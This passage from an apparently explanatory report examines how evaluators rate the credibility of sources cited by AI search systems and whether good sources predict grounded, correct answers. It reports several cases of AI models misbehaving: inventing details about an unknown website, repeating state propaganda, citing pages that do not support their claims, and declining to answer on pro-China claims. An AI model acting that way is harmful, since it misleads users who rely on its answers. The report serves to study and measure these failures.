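Yang and Menczer also told each model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican, and had it rate 2,683 sites whose audiences' politics they knew. They measured bias by subtracting the expert rating from the model's. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites in the Republican role, and eight favoured left-leaning sites in the Democratic role. With no assigned role, seven favoured left-leaning sites. Ratings from the Independent role agreed best with the experts'. This measure assumes that the experts were fair to both sides, which critics of the lists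 dispute. But the experiment shows that one sentence in a prompt can shift the ratings toward one political side, so an evaluator should publish the whole prompt.

Web search reduces refusals much more than it improves accuracy. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5-mini declined to rate 20% to 40% of domains without search, depending on the task, and about 5% with it. On a 0-to-1 scale, its scores differed from the aggregate rating by an average of 0.162 without search and 0.158 with it. Giving every domain the average score would have produced an error of 0.167.

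Part of this error may come from how the model uses the scale. A model that ranked every site correctly but scored each one 0.16 too high would have about the same error. An evaluator can remove that kind of error by calibrating the model's scores against a list's ratings, using domains that both have rated.

### Rating a domain from its links and articles

Kondrup and colleagues got better results by training their own models on the text each site publishes and the links between sites. Their best model used several months of both and had an average error of 0.107, or about 11 points out of 100, which is still too large to classify sites near a cut-off. The data cover 45 to 50 million domains in each month analysed, and evaluators can look up scores with a software package. The researchers also report 85% accuracy at separating credible domains from others, but most domains in that test come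 from datasets for detecting phishing, so the result is weak evidence about news sites.

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, rated domains from their articles alone. Their system never receives the domain's name. Llama 3.3 judges whether each article is factual, biased or propagandistic and whether its title is deceptive, using Google results to check the facts. Recent articles count for more:

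Weight = 1 / (year of the newest article − year of this article + 1)

A simple decision tree then turns the weighted shares into low, medium or high credibility. On 300 domains, the system matched MBFC's credibility rating 88.4% of the time with the date-based weights and 83.4% without them. The formula is crude because it counts calendar years, so an article from 31 December gets half the weight of one published the next day.

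The researchers also tested 60 domains with articles newer than Llama 3.3. Half of the sites were new and half were established. The article-based system rated 55 of them correctly (92%), and its five errors were each one level off, such as medium instead of low. GPT-5.5, when asked directly, rated 56% correctly. The comparison favours the article-based system because it had learned the boundaries between MBFC's rating levels from MBFC's ratings of the other domains.

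Most failures came from domains with few articles. The sample for act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article therefore carried 71% of the weight, and when Llama wrongly judged it factual, the domain's rating moved from medium to high. Fox News, which MBFC rates low in credibility, was rated high because the dataset had only one of its articles, which was neutral and accurate. No domain with eight or more articles was misclassified in the main test, and Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight recent articles.

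Asking a model about a new site by name can be unreliable even when the answer is correct. Llama 3.3 agreed with MBFC that gooddaytemple.com had low credibility, but only because it had no information about the site. Gemma 3 rated it medium and described it as a charity in Temple City, California, with annual reports, although the site was too new for the model to have any information about it.

A written profile of an outlet is easier to check than a score alone. *MEDIAREF* (2026) offers a public collection of "media background checks", which summarize an outlet's politics, factual reliability, editorial practices and ownership. If a model drafts such a profile for an unlisted site, a person can check whether any owner or charity it names exists before accepting a rating.

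### The circularity problem

Language models learn outlets' reputations from their training text. These reputations can influence which pages an AI search system cites and how another model grades those pages. If both models favour the same famous outlets, the system gets a good grade for sharing the grader's preference, whatever the pages contain. This resembles scoring NewsGuard AI with NewsGuard's list, except that nobody chose the models' implicit ratings or can inspect them.

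A grader from another company may still favour the same outlets as the model it grades. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of stories with the same content but different outlets' names. Models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets. In a second test, the models chose among three real articles on each of 3,855 events, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they picked. Instructions not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

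Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, measured the same effect in vision-language models. They made screenshots of news articles and changed only the outlet's name at the top. Across eight outlets, the credibility judgments of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correlated at 0.88 with MBFC's factual ratings. With so few outlets, the true correlation could be much lower. But if a model has learned outlet reputations similar to MBFC's ratings, its agreement with MBFC doesn't independently confirm the model's judgments or the ratings.

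The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. The table, calculated from the paper's average scores, shows how likely the model was to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether this was a credible news source.

| Outlet's reputation | Well-sourced version | Poorly sourced version |
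|---|---|---|
| High | 99% | 83% |
| Low | 27% | 1% |

The outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of the evidence. A web address alone also outweighed the evidence in four of the seven models tested. Yet when Liao and Cao asked Qwen whether an article cited specific sources, the outlet's name made almost no difference to the answer. The model could therefore recognize good sourcing but gave it less weight than the outlet's name when judging credibility.

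This effect would probably be smaller in page grading, because the question asked whether something was "a credible, trustworthy news source", and an outlet's name is much more relevant to that than to whether one article is sound. A prompt telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%. Khan and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because their prompt only told models what to avoid, while this one also told them what to use. An evaluator can't assume that either result will apply to a new judge.

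The best precaution is to remove the outlet's name and web address from the page before the model reads it. An evaluator can measure what remains of the problem by grading a few hundred pages twice, once with the real outlet's name and once with another's. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses a related design, in which models must choose between equally plausible facts from different kinds of source, such as newspapers and social media.

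Suppose two systems each cite 100 pages, of which 90 are sound. System A cites famous outlets, and the judge approves all 90 of its sound pages and eight of its ten flawed ones. System B cites little-known sites, and the judge approves 63 of its sound pages and none of its flawed ones. A scores 98% and B scores 63%, although both cite the same share of sound pages.

Hand-labelled pages can correct this. If the judge approves a share *s* of sound pages and a share *f* of flawed ones, then:

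True share of sound pages = (approved share − f) / (s − f)

For A, this gives (0.98 − 0.80) / (1.00 − 0.80), and for B, 0.63 / 0.70. Both equal 90%. The evaluator has to estimate *s* and *f* separately for famous and little-known outlets, because using the same values for both would leave the bias in place. The correction is also sensitive to small changes in the number of approvals when a judge approves most flawed pages. If the judge had approved 97 of A's pages instead of 98, the estimate would fall from 90% to 85%.

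### SourceBench

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade 3,996 web sources that 12 systems returned for 100 queries. Twenty queries came from each of five collections, covering shopping, multi-step research, fact-checking, debates and questions from the forum Quora. The systems were eight language models with web search, Google's ordinary search and three search tools built for AI.

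The judge, Qwen-Plus, reads the full text of a page and scores it from 1 to 5 on eight metrics. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, and the last column shows how far the judge's scores were from theirs on average.

| Metric | What earns a 5 | Judge's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | Answers the query without further searching | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | Supports claims with primary sources | 0.37 |
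| Objectivity | Neutral tone and several viewpoints | 0.50 |
| Freshness | Updated within about a year | 0.91 |
| Author accountability | Named author with verifiable credentials | 0.44 |
| Ownership | Discloses leadership, funding and contact details | 0.54 |
| Domain authority | Government, university, major news or established brand | 0.41 |
| Layout clarity | No intrusive advertising | 0.46 |

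The paper describes all these errors as within 0.5 points, but three are larger, including the error for freshness, which is nearly 1 point. The researchers used the same 45 pages to choose the examples in the judge's prompts, so the judge's errors on new pages may be even larger.

The overall score gives the first three metrics 1.5 times the weight of the others and converts the total to a scale of 100. GPT-5 came first with 89.1, followed by Grok-4.1-Fast with 83.4 and the search tool Gensee with 81.8. The other nine systems scored between 78.3 and 81.5, with Google's ordinary search seventh. Small differences among these are unreliable, because the judge's average score for a page was typically off by 0.2 out of 5, or 4 points out of 100. Averaging hundreds of pages reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct for any tendency of the judge to favour one kind of site.

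GPT-5's lead of almost six points is large, but about half of it comes from ownership, author accountability and domain authority. Only a quarter comes from the three content metrics, and GPT-5 ranked sixth for relevance. An evaluator who wanted pages that answer the question would put Gensee first. One of the paper's authors works for Gensee's maker, which is a reason for others to replicate the ranking.

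The search tool also affected source scores. Replacing Tavily with Gensee raised the score of a DeepSeek model without reasoning from 70.1 to 76.0, but lowered the score of DeepSeek's reasoning model from 75.8 to 74.1. A good result for one combination of model and search tool therefore can't be credited to either part alone.

SourceBench grades pages but still relies partly on domain labels. The judge receives each page's address and must give every .gov or .edu site a 5 for domain authority. It also does not search for evidence when it grades factual accuracy, so a false page with many respectable-looking references could score well. An evaluator could test pages more independently of their outlets by hiding the address, leaving out domain authority and checking a sample of claims separately.

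### NewsBench

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) uses grading standards taken from journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals. The benchmark has 3,135 political prompts, about half of them from real online discussions, and the researchers refresh about 500 every month. It measures source quality separately from the factual accuracy and neutrality of the answers.

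To score source quality, one model extracts every source an answer cites, and a second model assigns each source one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial content or informal. The second model also flags state-controlled media outlets, such as RT, CGTN and Al Jazeera, but not state-funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. A fixed formula turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100. The paper describes the formula only as developed from expert guidance, so outsiders can't see how much each type counts toward the score.

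The researchers tested the labels on about 150 sources, using experts who had not helped write the standards. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.83 for source type and 0.69 for state control. When they disagreed, a more senior expert decided.

The judge, GPT-5.2, chose the right source type for about 79% of the sources. Its F1 score was 0.75 for source type, with all six types weighted equally, and 0.95 for state control. Errors between types with similar values may matter little, but confusing a journal article with an advertisement would change a score more.

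| Model, May 2026 | Average source-quality score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 |

OpenAI made both the judge and GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 came third, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The averages exclude answers without sources.

The score reflects the types of source a model cites rather than the quality of each one, so a careful newspaper and a careless one both count as "journalistic". Wilde and colleagues plan to deduct points for invented sources, but the current version does not, so a made-up journal article could get the same credit as a real one. The state-control flag avoids a weakness of NewsGuard's rule on false content, because the judge can penalize Chinese state media without first disproving a claim. However, the flag also penalizes accurate reporting from state-controlled outlets, such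 as a correct football result from Al Jazeera.

### Choosing a method

The amount of computation needed depends on whether the evaluator rates domains or individual pages. For Yang's audit, a model could rate all 83,533 domains with one short request each. Grading every cited page as SourceBench does, with three prompts per page, would take up to 1.1 million long requests.

| | Domain list | Model-rated domain | Model-rated page |
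|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free or a licence fee | Low | High, and needs saved pages |
| Coverage | Mostly established outlets | Most domains, apart from refusals | Any page the evaluator can open |
| Repeatability | Exact with the same snapshot | Varies with model, prompt and search results | Varies with model, prompt and changes to the page |
| Typical errors | Ignores differences between articles | Mistaken identity, invented facts | Trust in famous names, acceptance of plausible falsehoods |

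A list is better when most citations go to established news outlets, or when others must be able to repeat the result exactly. Model ratings suit the many unlisted sites that are each cited only a few times, since a mistake about one of them barely affects the total.

Models can also do simpler tasks than scoring. *WildSEEK* (2026) uses a model to separate informational domains from others, then takes credibility scores from MBFC where they exist. According to the paper, MBFC covers only Western sources, so an evaluator working in other languages needs a different list.

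Rating individual pages is worthwhile when the subject is narrow and errors are dangerous, as with medical advice, or when two systems cite the same outlets but possibly different articles. For most audits, a random sample of pages is enough, as long as people label part of it to check the judge.

An evaluator can combine these methods. Suppose a system makes 1,000 citations, and a list rates the domains behind 300 of them. Researchers might rate the 20 most-cited missing domains by hand, covering another 200 citations. A model could then rate the domains behind the remaining 500. If 95% of the listed citations, 90% of the hand-rated ones and 70% of the model-rated ones are rated reliable, the total is 81.5%. Publishing the three figures separately lets readers see that the total depends heavily on the model's ratings. If the model's 70% were 10 points too low, the correct total would be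 86.5%.

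## Whether well-rated sources make for correct answers

An evaluator with a correct score for every outlet and page still would not know whether an AI system's answers are true. The cited page also has to support the statement beside it (measured as groundedness), and the statement has to be correct. Studies that measured sources and answers together suggest that good sources are a poor guide to whether statements are supported or correct.

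### Two wrong answers and a right one

Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview stating that Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission of April 2026, orbits the Moon. According to the pages it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The table compares this answer with two hypothetical ones, and assumes that the pages about Artemis II came from outlets with top NewsGuard scores.

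| Answer | Cited source | Outlet score | Groundedness | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis II orbits the Moon | Articles from outlets with 100 points | Pass | Fail | Wrong |
| No crewed Moon mission has launched since 1972 | A 2025 article from an outlet with 100 points | Pass | Pass | Wrong |
| Spain beat England 2–1 in the Euro 2024 final | A match report from TASS, with 15 points | Fail | Pass | Right |

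The outlet scores are misleading in all three cases. A groundedness check catches the error about Artemis II, because the cited pages contradict the answer. It misses the error about crewed missions, because the 2025 article was accurate when it appeared. The evaluator has to compare the answer with current facts to catch that error.

The football result cited to TASS would pass a check for groundedness or accuracy. An evaluator should still record the citation, because a system that cites TASS for football may also cite it for the war in Ukraine, where the outlet's low score matters more. Even on the war, an answer that cites a low-rated source can be correct, as were most of the answers citing Pravda sites that Alyukov and colleagues collected.

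### How evaluators score groundedness

To score groundedness, an evaluator splits an answer into statements, saves the cited pages, and has a person or a language model judge whether the pages support each statement. The score is the share of statements that the pages support.

Vykopal and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 for most of this work. The model filtered out questions and instructions, and rewrote each remaining statement to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. For each statement, a search program then picked the five best-matching passages from the cited pages. The model classified the statement as supported by these passages, contradicted by them or unverifiable from them.

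Other studies match statements to sources differently. Xu and colleagues compared each claim in an AI Overview with the full text of every page the overview cited. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) used a classifier called HallOumi to study AI Overviews on health, and scored only statements that had their own citation. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026) tested research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and judged each sentence against one cited page at a time.

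| Study | Evidence for each statement | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues | Five passages from the cited pages | 74% to 86%, by assistant |
| Xu and colleagues | All the pages the answer cites | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | The pages cited for that statement | 47%, or 57% after a correction |
| Onweller and colleagues | One cited page at a time | 24% to 77%, by model |

These percentages are not comparable. Suppose a sentence states that Spain won the Euro 2024 final 2–1 for a record fourth title, and cites one page for the score and another for the record. An evaluator who reads both pages together finds full support, but one who checks each page separately against the whole sentence would probably record two failures.

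Two methods gave very different results for health. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of the claims in AI Overviews on health, while Agnoli and colleagues found it for 47% of the statements they scored. The questions explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all for trending searches, while half of the questions used by Agnoli and colleagues were at least 31 words long. HallOumi was also too strict, finding support for 54% of a sample of 100 statements, compared with 67% when people judged them. Correcting for this raised the estimate for the whole study to 57%, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

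When a cited page changes or won't load, the missing support can also look like an error by the AI system. In the climate category, Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims, mainly because weather sites had updated their forecasts before the researchers saved the pages. The researchers did not save social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the overall share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. An evaluator should count claims with unreadable sources separately.

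### Credible sources and grounded answers

Vykopal and colleagues measured source credibility and groundedness in the same answers. They took 100 claims from fact-checking articles on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. For each claim they wrote six prompts, three in the voice of a user checking the claim and three in the voice of a user who believed it. They gave all 600 prompts to four assistants in the second half of 2025.

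| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Grounded statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% |

Perplexity ranks first for both its share of credible sources and the groundedness of its statements, but the other three assistants rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Qwen Chat is second on sources and last on groundedness, while GPT-5 is last on sources and second on groundedness. Four assistants are too few to prove that the two measures are unrelated, but an evaluator who looked only at sources would have preferred Qwen Chat to GPT-5.

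GPT-5's sources are also better than its last place suggests. Only 2.0% were non-credible. About 27% were neither credible nor non-credible, a group that includes social media, outlets that MBFC rates "Mixed", and probably Wikipedia.

Non-credible sources were rare, but some answers relied on them heavily. Only 1.1% of Qwen Chat's sources were non-credible, but when an answer cited at least one, such sources supported about 60% of its factual statements. An evaluator who reported only the 1.1% figure would miss this.

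The researchers also report the share of statements supported by credible sources. This should never be larger than the share supported by any source, but for Qwen Chat's health answers, 80.8% of statements are listed as supported by credible sources and only 77.3% as supported by any source. The two scores must rest on different answers or passages, so the gap between them can't show how many statements depend on weaker sources.

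Xu and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the sources in AI Overviews is largely independent of whether they support the claims. If so, a model could misrepresent a Reuters report as easily as a blog post, and better sources alone would not make its answers much more faithful to what they cite.

### Working links, relevant pages and unsupported statements

Onweller and colleagues checked three things separately for each citation: whether the link works, whether the page is about the right subject, and whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. They tested 14 models, and the table shows six of the 14. Newer versions have since replaced most of the models tested.

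| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a page on the right subject, but about half the time the page did not support the sentence that cited it. An evaluator who checked only links and relevance would rate GPT-5.4 close to Claude Opus 4.5, although their scores for support differ by 29 points.

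The last measure, which the paper calls "factual accuracy", actually tests groundedness, meaning whether the cited page supports the sentence. It can therefore pass a false sentence that repeats an error on the cited page and fail a true sentence that the page does not mention. The scoring is also strict, because the researchers' program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover.

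The paper describes a test with 130 research questions, but some of its success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with that number. All the rates fit 30 questions per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

The cited pages supported a smaller share of the models' sentences when the models searched more. With at most two tool calls, such as searches, the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's sentences and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, they supported 17% and 58%, though at least 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources. The scoring may also contribute, because when a model attaches more links to each sentence, the judge is more likely to find a page that supports only part of it. In either case, the outlets' ratings probably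 wouldn't show the decline.

AI search tools can credit the wrong outlet or give links that don't work, and looking up the cited domain's rating would not catch either error. In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article, its publisher and its web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

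### Good sources and correct verdicts

DeVerna and colleagues compared 15 models' verdicts with those of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models had to place each of 6,137 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or state that they lacked information. Only two, both from OpenAI, regularly cited sources.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Answers with a link | Answers citing the matching PolitiFact article |
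|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 63% | 44% |

GPT-4o with search and GPT-4o mini with search had the same ten most-cited sources, including PolitiFact, the Associated Press and CNN. Nearly all of their sources had good NewsGuard scores. Yet GPT-4o was right 16 percentage points more often than GPT-4o mini. The two models found the matching PolitiFact article about equally often, so the difference probably comes mainly from how they used what they found.

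The sources also leaned left by DomainDemo's measure of who shares them. This lean remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact, which scores about −0.3 and would count as centrist under Yang's cut-offs.

DeVerna and colleagues did not test whether answers with better-rated sources were more often correct. Their data would be poorly suited to such a test, because nearly all the sources were credible and few answers had poor sources to compare. The verdict scale also makes the task hard. A model that calls a claim "Mostly false" when PolitiFact's verdict is "False" gets no credit, although a reader would learn roughly the right thing.

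Agnoli and colleagues tested the relation between source quality and correct answers more directly. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 health questions into Google, and GPT-4.1 graded the AI Overviews against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. The researchers also scored each cited page on criteria such as whether it named its authors, gave references and disclosed its funding. Several of these criteria resemble NewsGuard's transparency criteria, but they apply to pages instead of outlets.

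| Measure of the sources | Correlation with accuracy and completeness |
|---|---|
| Authorship, references, dates and disclosure (JAMA criteria) | −0.05 |
| Qualified author or publisher, and support for seeing a doctor (HONcode) | 0.10 |
| Groundedness | 0.01 |

A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation between answers. AI Overviews scored 40% without citations and 39% with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer largely from what it learned in training, or write the answer and then look for matching sources.

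The scores detect different errors, which explains part of the result. The physicians' lists also penalize omissions, which accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost. A groundedness check examines only what the answer contains, so it misses omitted warnings but can catch unsupported instructions, such as one overview's advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

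Measurement errors could also hide a relation. The researchers scored about four statements for each overview with citations, and HallOumi's labels differed from people's on 19 of 100 statements. This makes each overview's groundedness score imprecise, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The correlation was slightly higher on shorter questions, at 0.06. The study is good evidence that these source scores can't replace checking the answers, but weaker evidence that sources make no difference.

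### The NPR and NewsGuard test

In their test of foreign propaganda, NPR and NewsGuard scored the answers and checked the sources separately. The 30 questions covered 15 false narratives that had spread since December 2025, with one neutral question about each narrative and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. In July 2026 they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines.

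NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it challenged the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled".

The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries in search engines did so less often, but still more than half the time. Google's AI Overviews usually debunked the claim, Bing's summaries usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so Bing's result is based on at most 14 summaries.

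NPR also found that complete failures were less common for chatbots than for ordinary search engines, and more common for AI summaries. The test favored the search engines, because a first page of results passed if it had a single relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood uncritically.

NPR used several lists of state-controlled and state-aligned sites to identify state media among the sources. The chatbots cited such sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, but failed less often. The frequency of these citations therefore does not explain the difference in failure rates.

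Claude, however, cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a false claim than in answers that succeeded. If Claude failed about as often as the average chatbot, this comparison includes only seven or eight failures. The subject of a claim may also explain both the poor sources and the failures, because when only state media have covered it, a chatbot can find only poor sources and little evidence against the claim.

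One question was about a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard reports that Copilot, when asked a similar question about the president's impeachment, repeated a false claim from AmigoNews.net, part of a network of fake news sites. An outlet score would catch Copilot's error if the list of rated outlets included that site.

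A domain-level rating might not catch an error by Meta AI, which attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the French magazine Le Point. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it. An evaluator who scored the outlet named in the answer would have given credit for citing a real magazine. Searching for the article would have exposed the mistake.

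### NewsGuard's AI False Claims Monitor

NewsGuard's AI False Claims Monitor tests each chatbot on ten false claims, presenting each claim in three ways, and scores the answers rather than their sources. Analysts label each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a warning to be careful counts as misinformation.

NewsGuard has reported its results both as the share of answers that repeat a false claim and as a "fail rate" that also counts non-responses. The two measures can show opposite trends. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. The fail rate therefore fell from about 49% (18% + 31%) to 35%, which is an improvement.

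Refusals also affect comparisons between chatbots. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report for NewsGuard that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western chatbots. Most of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to respond. A refusal leaves users uninformed but does not give them false information. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) also found that counting non-answers as errors changed the ranking of nine Chinese systems.

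The Monitor's sample is too small to separate chatbots with similar scores. If one chatbot repeats false claims in three of 30 answers and another in five, they score 10% and 17%. Their plausible ranges are roughly 3% to 26% and 7% to 34% if all 30 answers are independent. The real ranges are wider because the answers are related: a chatbot that gets a claim wrong on one prompt may get it wrong on all three prompts about it.

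Testing more chatbots does not add more claims, so the combined fail rate still depends on which claims are chosen. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the combined rate for 11 chatbots fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. The models are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, and a different set of claims could explain most of the drop. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers in January 2026. Comparing this figure with the 35% from August 2025 requires the same caution.

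The prompts also affect the overall score. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 20% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to users trying to produce misinformation. If the three types were equally common, its overall score would be 28%, although it rarely misleads people who ask neutral questions.

The Monitor's claims are also all false, like those in the NPR test. A chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score on both tests, but not on DeVerna and colleagues' test, where PolitiFact had rated about a quarter of the claims "True" or "Mostly true". The Monitor can show large differences in how chatbots handle the same ten false claims, but not how often chatbots are wrong in general.

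### Testing the relation in an audit

An evaluator can test whether source scores predict correct answers by recording three things for each answer: the lowest outlet score among its sources, the share of grounded statements, and whether the answer is correct. The questions should have known answers and include both true and false claims.

Testing whether answers that cite poorly rated sources are less often correct requires many answers, because most systems rarely cite such sources. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answers cite at least one. If 75% of those 50 answers are correct, compared with 90% of the others, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. With 200 answers, only ten would cite a poorly rated source, and the margin of error would be about 27 points.

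Such a difference could still come from the questions, since those on obscure subjects have fewer good sources and are harder to answer. The evaluator can reduce this problem by asking one system each question several times, or asking several systems, and comparing only answers to the same question. If the answers that cite poorly rated outlets are still wrong more often, the difficulty of the question can't be the reason.
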